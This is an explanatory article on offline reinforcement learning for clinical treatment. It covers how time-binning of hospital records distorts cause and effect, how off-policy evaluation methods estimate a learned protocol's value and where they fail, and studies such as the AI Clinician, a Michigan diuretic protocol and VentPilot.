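Cutting a patient's record into time steps can remove a doctor's reason for a treatment from the data the algorithm learns from, even when the original record contains it. Q-learning needs a regular sequence of states, actions and rewards, but hospital records are rarely so regular. A nurse may measure glucose three times in an hour and then not again until morning, and a doctor may change a dose within minutes or leave it alone all day. Researchers usually divide each record into windows of equal length, average the measurements in each window into one state, and combine the treatments into one action. They call this binning, a form of temporal resampling.

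Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 used resampled data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and one modelled the timing. The intervals in the review range from 10 minutes, for weaning patients off ventilators, to six months, for breast cancer screening. Sepsis studies usually use four-hour windows. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trace this convention to the AI Clinician, and ten of the 13 earlier studies they list used only four-hour windows.

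### A glucose reading at 10:05

Suppose a patient in intensive care is on an insulin drip of 2 units an hour. At 10:05 the patient's glucose is 14 mmol/L, which is too high, so at 10:20 the doctor raises the drip to 4 units an hour. By 11:50 glucose is down to 9.

| Window | Glucose readings | Average glucose | Average insulin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 to 08:00 | 7 at 06:00 | 7 | 2 |
| 08:00 to 12:00 | 14 at 10:05, 9 at 11:50 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
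| 12:00 to 16:00 | 7 at 14:00 | 7 | 4 |

The averages misrepresent the care, since nobody gave insulin at 2.8 units an hour. The analyst must also decide which patient state to pair with the insulin rate in the middle row.

The average glucose in the same row, the obvious choice for the state, includes the reading at 11:50, which the extra insulin had already lowered. The algorithm then learns to choose a dose from a state that partly results from that dose and that no doctor or protocol could know at 10:20.

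Using the glucose from the row above instead removes the future reading, but it also removes the 10:05 reading that prompted the change. The record now shows a patient with a normal glucose of 7 who got more insulin and whose glucose then rose to 11.5, so insulin appears to raise glucose.

### Pairing a state with an action from the same window

Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo examined the same-window pairing in *Off by a Beat* (npj Digital Medicine, May 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in about 80% of the papers they investigated on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including their own earlier work.

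In sepsis, a vasopressor given early in a time step raises blood pressure for the rest of it, so the record can pair a high dose with a fairly normal average pressure. A protocol learned from such records may then recommend the drug for patients whose pressure is normal without it. Researchers showed that protocols with this flaw would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. If the test data have the same misalignment between dose and pressure, the usual performance measures don't reveal the problem.

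Their remedy is to shift the action index back one step, which in the table pairs the insulin rate from 08:00 to 12:00 with the glucose from 04:00 to 08:00. In simulations based on clinical data, the misaligned algorithm left simulated mortality unchanged, while the corrected one reduced it by 8–10%. Emory University doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of deaths. If 15% of patients would otherwise die, a proportional reduction would lower mortality to about 14%, and a percentage-point reduction would lower it to 5–7%.

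### What the one-step shift leaves wrong

Frost and colleagues found cause and effect reversed even after applying this shift. They studied 12,238 patients on insulin drips in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records from a Massachusetts hospital. They found 41,391 pairs of events in which either glucose above 10 mmol/L preceded an increase in insulin within four hours, or glucose below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a decrease or stop within the same window. The median response took 14 minutes for high glucose and 8 minutes for low.

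Even with one-hour windows, over 70% of these pairs fell inside a single window, and the share rose as the windows got longer. This happened because the response times were short. If window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour one.

The study counts every pair that shares a window as reversed, which probably overstates how many of these records are misleading. High glucose often lasts for hours. If the reading at 06:00 had been 13 instead of 7, the shifted record would show high glucose followed by more insulin, which is close to what happened. The distortion is greatest when a patient's condition changes suddenly and the doctor reacts at once.

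Averaging also hides dangerous values. Glucose readings of 3 and 9 average to 6, so an episode of hypoglycaemia becomes a normal state. Frost and colleagues found that averaging masked a significant number of low and high readings, and that binning often merged several insulin changes into one action.

These findings are consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, who compared shifted records with misaligned ones. Frost and colleagues compared shifted records with records that kept their original times. The shift can therefore be an improvement and still leave a serious error. For the decision at 10:20, the same-window state includes information from up to 100 minutes later, while the shifted state includes nothing from the preceding 140 minutes.

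### Why more binned records don't help

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes the bias from cutting up time as a form of confounding. In the insulin example, the glucose at 10:05 influences both the dose and the later glucose, but the shifted state leaves it out. Severity played the same role in the hospital example of the previous section. Unlike severity, the glucose reading was recorded, so an analyst with the original archive can put it back.

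Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove when a condensed record is still good enough to evaluate a new protocol at a single decision. For each action the new protocol may take, the ratio of the action's probability under that protocol to its probability under the doctors must be the same for all patients whom the condensed record treats as identical. An analyst who has only the binned data can't check whether this condition holds.

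Suppose some patients have glucose readings of 6 and 6, while others have 3 and 9, so both groups average 6. Doctors leave the insulin unchanged for 90% of the steady patients and 10% of the others, and a new protocol would leave it unchanged for everyone. The ratio of the protocol's probability of leaving it unchanged to the doctors' is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, for the steady patients and 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, for the others, so the condition fails.

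If 10% of these patients are steady, the group whose insulin stayed the same is half steady and half unsteady, because 10% × 90% equals 90% × 10%. Suppose half of that group did well. If they were all the steady patients, 10% of patients would do well under the new protocol, but if they were all the unsteady ones, 90% would. The averages are consistent with both possibilities, and adding more patients doesn't change that. The example is extreme, but some ambiguity remains whenever doctors responded to a difference that the averages don't show and the new protocol doesn't respond in the same way.

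### A trial on 30 virtual patients

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes to test how much binning harms a protocol in use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The researchers used 18 virtual patients for training, six for tuning and six for testing.

An algorithm deliberately trained to only 70–80% of its best performance took the doctor's place. Each insulin rate it set stayed in force for a random period between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers prepared its records in four ways: with the original timing, in two-hour windows, in four-hour windows, and in 10-minute steps. The 10-minute version, called interpolation, treats a dose held for an hour as six separate decisions. The researchers trained three algorithms on each version. Two were offline reinforcement learning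 methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, and the third copied the recorded decisions.

With the original timing, both reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the stand-in doctor. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the stand-in doctor, and up to 60% worse than the protocols trained on the original timing. Two-hour windows gave better results than four-hour windows but still did not improve on the stand-in doctor. Interpolation did better still, but only implicit Q-learning achieved a modest gain with it.

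A retrospective check would not have caught the failures. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original and interpolated records but far too optimistic on the binned ones, because it was trained on the same distorted sequences as the protocols. The study reports an error of 1.5 to 3 times but describes it in two ways. The abstract compares predicted results with those the protocols achieved, while the results section describes predicted improvements for protocols that only matched or fell below the stand-in doctor. These measures can differ a lot. If a protocol achieves half the doctor's score but is predicted to achieve 1.5 times the doctor's score, the prediction is three times the achieved score.

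Interpolation fails because a protocol trained on 10-minute steps learns that it can correct a dose 10 minutes later, so it may choose a rate that is safe for 10 minutes but dangerous if held for two hours. But these protocols also did worse than expected when they could act every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions create more opportunities for a small error to lead to an unfamiliar state, where further errors follow.

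The simulation put protocols learned from long windows at a disadvantage. No dose lasted more than two hours, so every full four-hour window merged at least two decisions. The researchers tested the protocols with decisions either every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never on a four-hour schedule. The 60% loss therefore includes the effect of using a protocol learned from four-hour windows at a faster pace. That mismatch is realistic in a hospital, but the loss might be smaller on a ward that reviewed doses strictly every four hours.

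### Shorter windows in sepsis

Shorter windows might reduce the problem if long ones cause it. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays, using the one-step shift and the same patients throughout. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a score is roughly an estimated survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.1. For a fair comparison, Sun and Tang tested every protocol on records cut at each of the four lengths. The table gives scores and 95% intervals for two of those lengths.

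| Window used in training | Tested on one-hour records | Tested on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 94.9 (92.7 to 96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1 to 98.0) | 94.9 (92.7 to 96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4) | 94.4 (92.0 to 96.3) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results. They discount the four-hour protocol's score of 97.6 on one-hour records because few patients in those records had been treated as that protocol would have treated them. But the intervals around the scores overlap widely, and the doctors' score falls within or very close to all of them. The ranking also depends on the learning method. These protocols used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' policy, and when Sun and Tang replaced it with a neural network, the four-hour protocol's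 score on one-hour records fell to 90.6.

The scores on four-hour records are nearly identical partly because of how the protocols were tested. Those records give the patient's state only once every four hours, so a one-hour protocol could choose only one action per window, which the researchers repeated for the remaining three hours. The test therefore can't measure the advantage of reacting faster.

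Shorter windows also make protocols harder to evaluate. An 80-hour stay contains 10 decisions with eight-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows, and each extra decision is another chance for the protocol and the doctors to disagree. After the roughly 2,750 test stays were weighted for agreement with the new protocol, the one-hour protocol's score on one-hour records rested on the equivalent of about 48 stays, compared with 341 on eight-hour records. Because all of the test records were divided into fixed windows, the study can't show how any of these protocols would perform at the times when doctors actually make decisions.

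### Keeping the original intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend a semi-Markov model, which keeps each decision at its recorded time and takes account of how long it lasted. The Q-learning update needs only a small change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ^Δt · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the total reward collected during that time, discounted step by step. The other terms are unchanged. In the insulin example, the state at 10:20 now includes the glucose of 14, the action is a rate of 4 units an hour, and the next state is the patient's condition at the doctor's next decision.

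Frost and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99 for each 10-minute step. If a dose lasts 10 minutes, the model multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99. If it lasts two hours, the factor is 0.99¹², or about 0.89. An ordinary model that discounted once per decision, however long the dose lasted, would use 0.99 both times. The same correction would help a diabetes clinic whose patients return after one to six months.

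*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapts three existing algorithms in this way. In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best protocol. The researchers report similar results on trial data about warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes.

The evidence for semi-Markov models in hospitals is weaker, because the timing of decisions in Frost and colleagues' simulation was random. Real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them. A semi-Markov model can learn this pattern if the reason for the worry is in the state. But if a nurse calls the doctor back after 20 minutes because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down, short intervals will go with bad outcomes for a reason that isn't in the model's data. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to more complex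 clinical settings. Binning may also do less damage to the many measurements in a real record than to the simulator's few. The simulation tested irregular decisions but not irregular measurements, since it reported glucose every 10 minutes.

The simulator also marked every decision, including those that left the dose unchanged. A hospital record shows when a doctor changed the drip, but it may have no entry for a doctor who checked the glucose at 09:00 and chose to do nothing. An analyst who wants to keep the original intervals must first work out when the decisions took place.

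## Can past records show that a learned protocol beats clinicians?

Before a clinic adopts a learned protocol, the only evidence about it comes from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Off-policy evaluation estimates the protocol's value from those patients' records. Even if the records contain every confounder and show when every decision was made, the estimate can still be far off, because few patients will have received the treatments that the protocol recommends. An analyst can reweight the patients who did receive them, train a model to predict what would have happened to the others under the protocol, or combine the two methods.

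### Importance sampling

Reweighting goes by the name of importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the total reward of patient n, and the product runs over that patient's decisions. π_e(a | s) is the probability that the new protocol takes action a in state s, and π_b(a | s) is the same probability for the clinicians. The hospital example used weights of this kind, for a single decision, to recover the true death rate of 30%. The estimate is correct on average if the state includes every confounder, the clinicians' probabilities are right, and the clinicians sometimes took every action that the protocol may recommend.

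Most learned protocols always choose the same action in a given state, so the numerator is 1 if the clinician did what the protocol recommends and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement therefore removes the patient from the calculation. Suppose clinicians choose the protocol's action half the time at each of ten decisions. The chance that a patient's care follows the protocol throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An archive of 10,000 patients would contain about 10 whose care did, each with a weight of 1,024.

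If nine of the ten survive, the estimated survival rate is 9 × 1,024 ÷ 10,000, or 92%. If all ten survive, it is 102%. The number of matching patients also varies by chance and could easily be seven or 13. If the true survival rate under the protocol is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is about 30 percentage points.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

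V̂ = Σ wₙRₙ ÷ Σ wₙ

With nine survivors among ten matching patients, this gives an estimate of 90%. The estimate can never exceed 100%, and its standard error falls to about 9 points, which is still too large to detect a realistic improvement in treatment. Reducing the error to one point would take 900 matching patients, and therefore an archive of more than 900,000.

The weighted form is more stable but has some bias, which shrinks as the archive grows. In an archive of one patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals that patient's outcome, whichever protocol the analyst is testing. Another variant, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes care, where rewards arrive throughout treatment, but helps much less in sepsis if the only reward comes after the last decision.

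### Effective sample size

The ten matching patients in this example are the effective sample. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, define the effective sample size as the number of patient histories in which the proposed and the recorded treatments agree. When the weights differ between patients, analysts commonly use

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² ÷ Σ wₙ²

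For ten patients with equal weights, this gives 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, it gives 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that patient.

In the 2018 analysis, Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis protocol and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a protocol that always recommended the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. In the Korean stroke registry, Rhee found an effective sample size of 0.21%, although each patient had only two decisions. About that share would remain if doctors agreed with the protocol less than once in 20 decisions.

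A small effective sample can be biased as well as noisy. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted estimator, a protocol of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others, because the only patients whose care matched it were those who had never needed either treatment. In theory the weights correct for this by counting a severely ill patient whom doctors left untreated very heavily, but the correction works only if the records include at least a few such patients.

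Suppose the doctors in the hospital example treat every severe patient and 20% of mild ones. For a protocol that treats no one, weighted importance sampling uses only the untreated mild patients and estimates mortality at 10%, when the true figure is 30%. Analysts can detect the problem from the weights, which should average about 1 over the whole archive. Here, 800 of the 2,000 patients have a weight of 1.25 and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.5. It is this low because the severe half of the patients were all treated and so get zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues advise analysts to examine the distribution of the weights whenever they use these methods.

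### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation uses a model instead of weights. The analyst starts with a rough guess of Q, calculates a target for every recorded step, and trains the model to predict these targets from the state and action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ π_e(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next actions a′. The analyst repeats the procedure with the improved Q until its values settle, then averages the predictions for the protocol's first action over all patients. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while fitted Q-evaluation uses the value of the action the protocol would take. For a protocol that starts with drug B and never adds the insulin, fitted Q-evaluation therefore gives 0.9 instead of 1.3.

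This method uses the records far more efficiently. A patient whose care matched the protocol at nine of ten decisions gets zero weight in importance sampling, but here all ten steps help train the model. The analyst also doesn't need to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each action. However, the state must contain everything that matters for the outcome, and the model must predict well for the actions the protocol takes, including any that doctors rarely or never took in similar patients.

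Gottesman and colleagues give an example of how much a model can overestimate a protocol's value. They built a model of how patients' states change and used it to estimate the value of their sepsis protocol. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, the discount factor was 0.95, and the average stay had 13 steps. If nobody died, the value would be about 100 × 0.95¹³, or 51. With the actual mortality of 21%, the value of the doctors' care was about 30. The model's estimate for the protocol was 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

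### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weights to correct its errors. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, describe a version that works backwards from the last decision. In simplified notation, it is

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V̂(sₜ) is the model's prediction if the protocol takes over at decision t, and Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) is its prediction after the doctor's actual choice. The bracket contains the model's error, and ρₜ is the protocol's probability of making that choice divided by the doctors' probability of making it, at decision t alone. D is zero after the last decision.

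Suppose an analyst uses the hospital example to estimate mortality if nobody receives treatment. The model doesn't account for severity and predicts 18% for everyone. It therefore predicts 36 deaths among the 200 untreated severe patients, but 100 occurred, 64 more than predicted. Among the 800 untreated mild patients, 80 died, 64 fewer than the 144 predicted. With the correct weights of 5 for severe patients and 1.25 for mild patients, the correction is (64 × 5 − 64 × 1.25) ÷ 2,000, or 12 percentage points. This raises the estimate from 18% to the true 30%.

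If the model accounts for severity but the weights don't, the model's errors cancel out within each group, so there is nothing to correct and the estimate is again 30%. The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts needs to be right. But if nobody recorded severity, neither part can account for it and the estimate stays at 18%. In real archives both parts are usually somewhat wrong, and the method still multiplies ratios over long sequences, as importance sampling does.

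### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, and much of the later debate about off-policy evaluation concerns it or similar protocols. They trained it on MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Massachusetts intensive care database. The analysis covered patients who met the standard definition of sepsis, from about 24 hours before its estimated onset to 48 hours after. They divided the records into four-hour windows and grouped patients with similar measurements into clusters, which served as the states.

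In each time window, the protocol chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible dose combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers compared the protocol with the doctors using weighted importance sampling and estimated a higher value for the protocol. They also reported that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doses matched the protocol's.

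Other researchers have made similar claims. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) used records from the same hospital and reported a higher recovery rate than clinicians achieved. An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, discusses Su and colleagues' algorithm for fluid treatment. Patients who received close to the volume it recommended had the lowest mortality, but the editorial describes the algorithm's clinical usefulness as limited because nobody had tested it prospectively.

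The hospital example shows why lower mortality among patients whose care matched a protocol is weak evidence for that protocol. If the protocol treats no one, the matching patients are the untreated ones, who died less often because most of them had mild illness. Adopting the protocol would still raise overall mortality.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real sepsis records. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose their learned protocol recommended and the dose the patient received. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference was zero. They drew the same plot for a protocol that chose doses at random and for one that never gave treatment. Those curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

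For the protocol that never treats, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses. The other curves looked similar because of how the researchers had grouped the doses into levels. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so every level except the highest was close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a protocol recommended the highest level, its plot mostly showed the same relationship between the dose received and mortality.

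Gottesman's 2018 paper came out before the AI Clinician and tested a similar protocol, so it is not a direct rebuttal. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who helped build the AI Clinician, co-authored both that paper and the 2019 guidelines. The guidelines cite the AI Clinician as an example of the approach and warn that evaluation from records is especially prone to small effective samples. Three of the AI Clinician's developers therefore publicly endorsed the main statistical objections, although this doesn't establish how large the errors were in their own study.

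Jeter and colleagues responded to the AI Clinician in 2019 by looking at the treatment it suggested for individual patients, which an average value can hide. Gottesman and colleagues had also found strange recommendations this way. Their learned protocols tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so an option doctors had hardly ever tried looked better. When they let an algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation far more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to help a patient in trouble. The excess disappeared once the algorithm could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

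They also tested how much the protocol depended on the clustering. They repeated the whole procedure four times with 100 clusters, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The new protocols recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. An evaluation of one protocol therefore reveals little about the others that the same data and method could have produced.

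### When random doses outperform doctors

A simple way to test an estimator is to apply it to a protocol that is obviously bad. Luo and colleagues did this on sepsis records prepared largely as they were for the AI Clinician, but with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. They compared ten protocols: four learned by reinforcement learning, one that a neural network learned by copying doctors, and five naive ones, such as giving random doses. They used nine measures, five that estimated a protocol's value and four that measured its similarity to the doctors' decisions. With three rewards, 13 groups of patients and five random seeds, this made 17,550 evaluations.

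The table shows some of the results for all test patients. The reward is based on NEWS2, a score hospitals use to detect deterioration. It subtracts a patient's risk score at every step and a further 1 for death, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Protocol | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
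| Copy of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The doctors actually scored −4.39. According to weighted importance sampling, random doses would have done better than the doctors and most of the learned protocols. Another naive protocol scored highest, at −3.78. The doubly robust estimates are even less plausible, because every protocol in the table beats the doctors by a wide margin, including the one that gives everyone the highest doses. A value of −0.19 would mean that patients showed almost no signs of illness throughout.

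Luo and colleagues argue that a naive protocol should never win. That is too strict when −3.78 counts as a win over −3.79, since differences this small can be due to chance. The comparison with doctors is more informative. If an estimator rates random doses above the treatment given by trained intensive care doctors, a similar advantage for a learned protocol is no reason to adopt it. The experiments used a single sepsis data set, so the size of the problem may differ in other data.

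The results also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network won most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did with the survival reward. With a third reward, based on organ failure and blood lactate, the model that imitated the doctors won more often than any reinforcement learning protocol.

Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model of the clinicians' policy, which was least accurate for rare actions, the ones that produce the largest weights. Errors also multiply across decisions. If the model puts the doctors' probability at 45% instead of 50% at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight comes out almost three times too large. The researchers tried to fix this with calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, but this pushed more probabilities close to 0 or 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some naive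 protocols still scored higher than the doctors.

They are more optimistic about certain groups of patients. Among those whose risk fell quickly but with large fluctuations, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 with weighted importance sampling, against −3.41 for the doctors. But random doses also beat the doctors in this group, scoring −3.14. This group was also one of 12, and the best result among many noisy comparisons is likely to be exaggerated.

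Estimators may also struggle because the records contain little information about what the doses do. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) found, in preliminary results, that knowing the doctors' actions did not significantly improve predictions of changes in sepsis severity. If doctors treat similar patients in similar ways, the records offer few contrasts from which to learn the effect of a dose. The paper also notes that studies with clinicians often found the recommendations of learned sepsis protocols spurious, even though retrospective measures favoured those protocols.

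### Ranking candidates

Choosing between learned protocols is easier than measuring their value, because an estimator that overestimates every protocol's value by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared how well different estimators ranked protocols in a simulation of sepsis treatment. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the best ranking but required the most computing. They suggested discarding the weakest candidates with an estimator that needs less computing, then ranking the rest with fitted Q-evaluation.

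Even a correct ranking of protocols doesn't show that the top one is better than the doctors. The ranking may also be wrong, because estimation errors can differ between candidates. They did in Frost and colleagues' simulation, where an analyst relying on fitted Q-evaluation could have picked a protocol trained on long windows over a better one.

### The Michigan diuretic study

Tang and Wiens later worked on *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shows what a careful retrospective evaluation can achieve. The learned protocol decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys. The data covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed oxygen soon after admission. The researchers developed the protocol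 on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

The protocol was designed so that it could be evaluated from the records. It divides patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, the choice of treatment appeared to make little difference, so the protocol leaves the decision to the doctor. In another 22, it recommends what most doctors did. It departs from the majority in only two states, where it always recommends the drug and doctors gave it about a third of the time.

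| Patients | Stays | Effective sample | Mortality under doctors | Estimated mortality under protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 6,805 | 3,168 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Stays that included either of the two states | 2,152 | 550 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

These effective samples are far larger than the 25 patients in Gottesman's sepsis analysis, mainly because the protocols defer to doctors. When the researchers removed deferral, no protocol's effective sample reached 10% of the validation data. A protocol that is easy to evaluate therefore changes little. The learned protocol disagreed with clinicians 21% of the time, slightly less often than clinicians disagreed among themselves (23%).

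For all patients, the estimated reduction in mortality was 0.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the interval includes zero. For stays that included either of the two states, the estimated reduction was 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8). That is about 12 deaths instead of 21 in an effective sample of 550.

Confounding could explain a difference of that size. Patients in the two states tended to be older and to have mildly impaired kidneys, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made doctors hesitate. If doctors withheld the drug from the frailest patients within each state, those who received it would have done better even without it. The researchers defined the states using 243 features and found similar improvements with three other estimators. But all four estimators used the same records, so a confounder missing from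 them would affect every estimate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call retrospective evaluation a preliminary step before prospective studies.

The result also depended on the pipeline's design. With a single split of the data and a single definition of the states, the worst protocol had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%.

### VentPilot and agreement with doctors

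VentPilot recommends ventilator settings and takes intensive care doctors' preferences into account. Researchers in Seoul and at three American institutions, including the Mayo Clinic, published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. Azra Bihorac, who works on similar methods, summarises the evidence in a commentary for Nonalgorithmic, *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for validation at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 for external validation at the Mayo Clinic.

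After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually those on which a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the doctors, but it estimated the study's reward, so the figures for extra days do not come from it.

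No patient received care guided by VentPilot. Bihorac points out that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage, and that doctors may have chosen a setting because of a change the data captured poorly. Weighting can correct only for recorded differences between patients, though this still makes the comparison stronger than a plain plot of mortality against agreement. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

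Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure of safety, because a protocol can agree with them by copying the withdrawal of vasopressors from patients in comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that mean squared error, used here to measure how far a protocol's doses are from the doctors', does not detect this flaw.

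Agreement with clinicians doesn't show that a system would improve on their decisions, even when the data are collected prospectively. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the plan for an international observational study, uses as its main outcome the share of time that clinicians' ventilator settings fall within the system's recommended range. A high share would show that the advice resembles current practice, but a system that always agreed with clinicians couldn't improve on their decisions.

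### Evaluating a protocol for another hospital

A protocol that was correctly evaluated in one hospital can fail in another with a different mix of patients, even if the drug has the same effect on each kind of patient in both. Suppose treatment in the hospital example lowers deaths among severe patients from 50% to 40% but raises deaths among mild patients from 10% to 12%. If half the patients are severe, mortality is 26% when everyone is treated and 30% when no one is. In a hospital where only 10% of patients are severe, mortality is 14.8% when everyone is treated and 14% when no one is, so treating no one is the better protocol there.

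An analyst can correct for this if both hospitals record severity. Differences in care are harder to correct for. Across studies of intensive care, the share of deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%, according to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. A reduced vasopressor dose could therefore indicate recovery in one hospital and comfort care in another. Gottesman and colleagues note that a protocol may stop working within a year, even in its own hospital, if treatment standards change.

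VentPilot's result at the Mayo Clinic makes it less likely that the association in Seoul was due to chance or local record-keeping habits. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because both comparisons will favour VentPilot if easier-to-manage patients at both hospitals receive care closer to its recommendations. The Michigan study tested its protocol on a later year at the same hospital, so it provides some evidence about changes over time but none about other hospitals.

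### Using the estimates to reject protocols

Off-policy evaluation is more useful for rejecting a protocol than for approving one. A research team can drop a candidate if its effective sample is tiny, if random doses score equally well, or if its advantage disappears with a different estimator. These checks put no patient at risk, and a mistaken rejection only means losing a candidate that might have worked. Passing them doesn't show that patients would benefit, because the estimate still depends on assumptions that the team can't verify from the records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis care, concludes that clinicians should treat most such results as hypotheses, not instructions.

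The weights also show where the archive has little or no data, so a team can see which of a protocol's recommendations are guesses. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, where doctors already disagree and the archive contains both choices. The two patient states in the Michigan study fit that description. Doctors gave the diuretic to about a third of these patients and withheld it from the rest, so a trial could assign either option without departing from current care.

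## What goes wrong when the real outcome comes late and a surrogate stands in for it?

A diabetes clinic may wait ten years to learn whether a patient's kidneys stayed healthy, and by then it has made hundreds of decisions about that patient. An algorithm that waits for such outcomes learns slowly, from incomplete records. Designers therefore often reward it for improving something they can measure sooner, such as blood glucose. The resulting protocol improves that measurement whether or not the patient benefits.

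### An outcome a year away

For a given discount factor, a late outcome loses more weight when the steps are shorter. With γ at 0.99, an outcome a year away keeps 89% of its weight under monthly reviews, but only about 2.6% (0.99³⁶⁵) if an app makes a decision every day. If the designer scores a heart attack at −30 and a high glucose reading at −1, a heart attack next year counts for less than a high reading tomorrow, so the app will avoid the high reading even if that leads to the heart attack.

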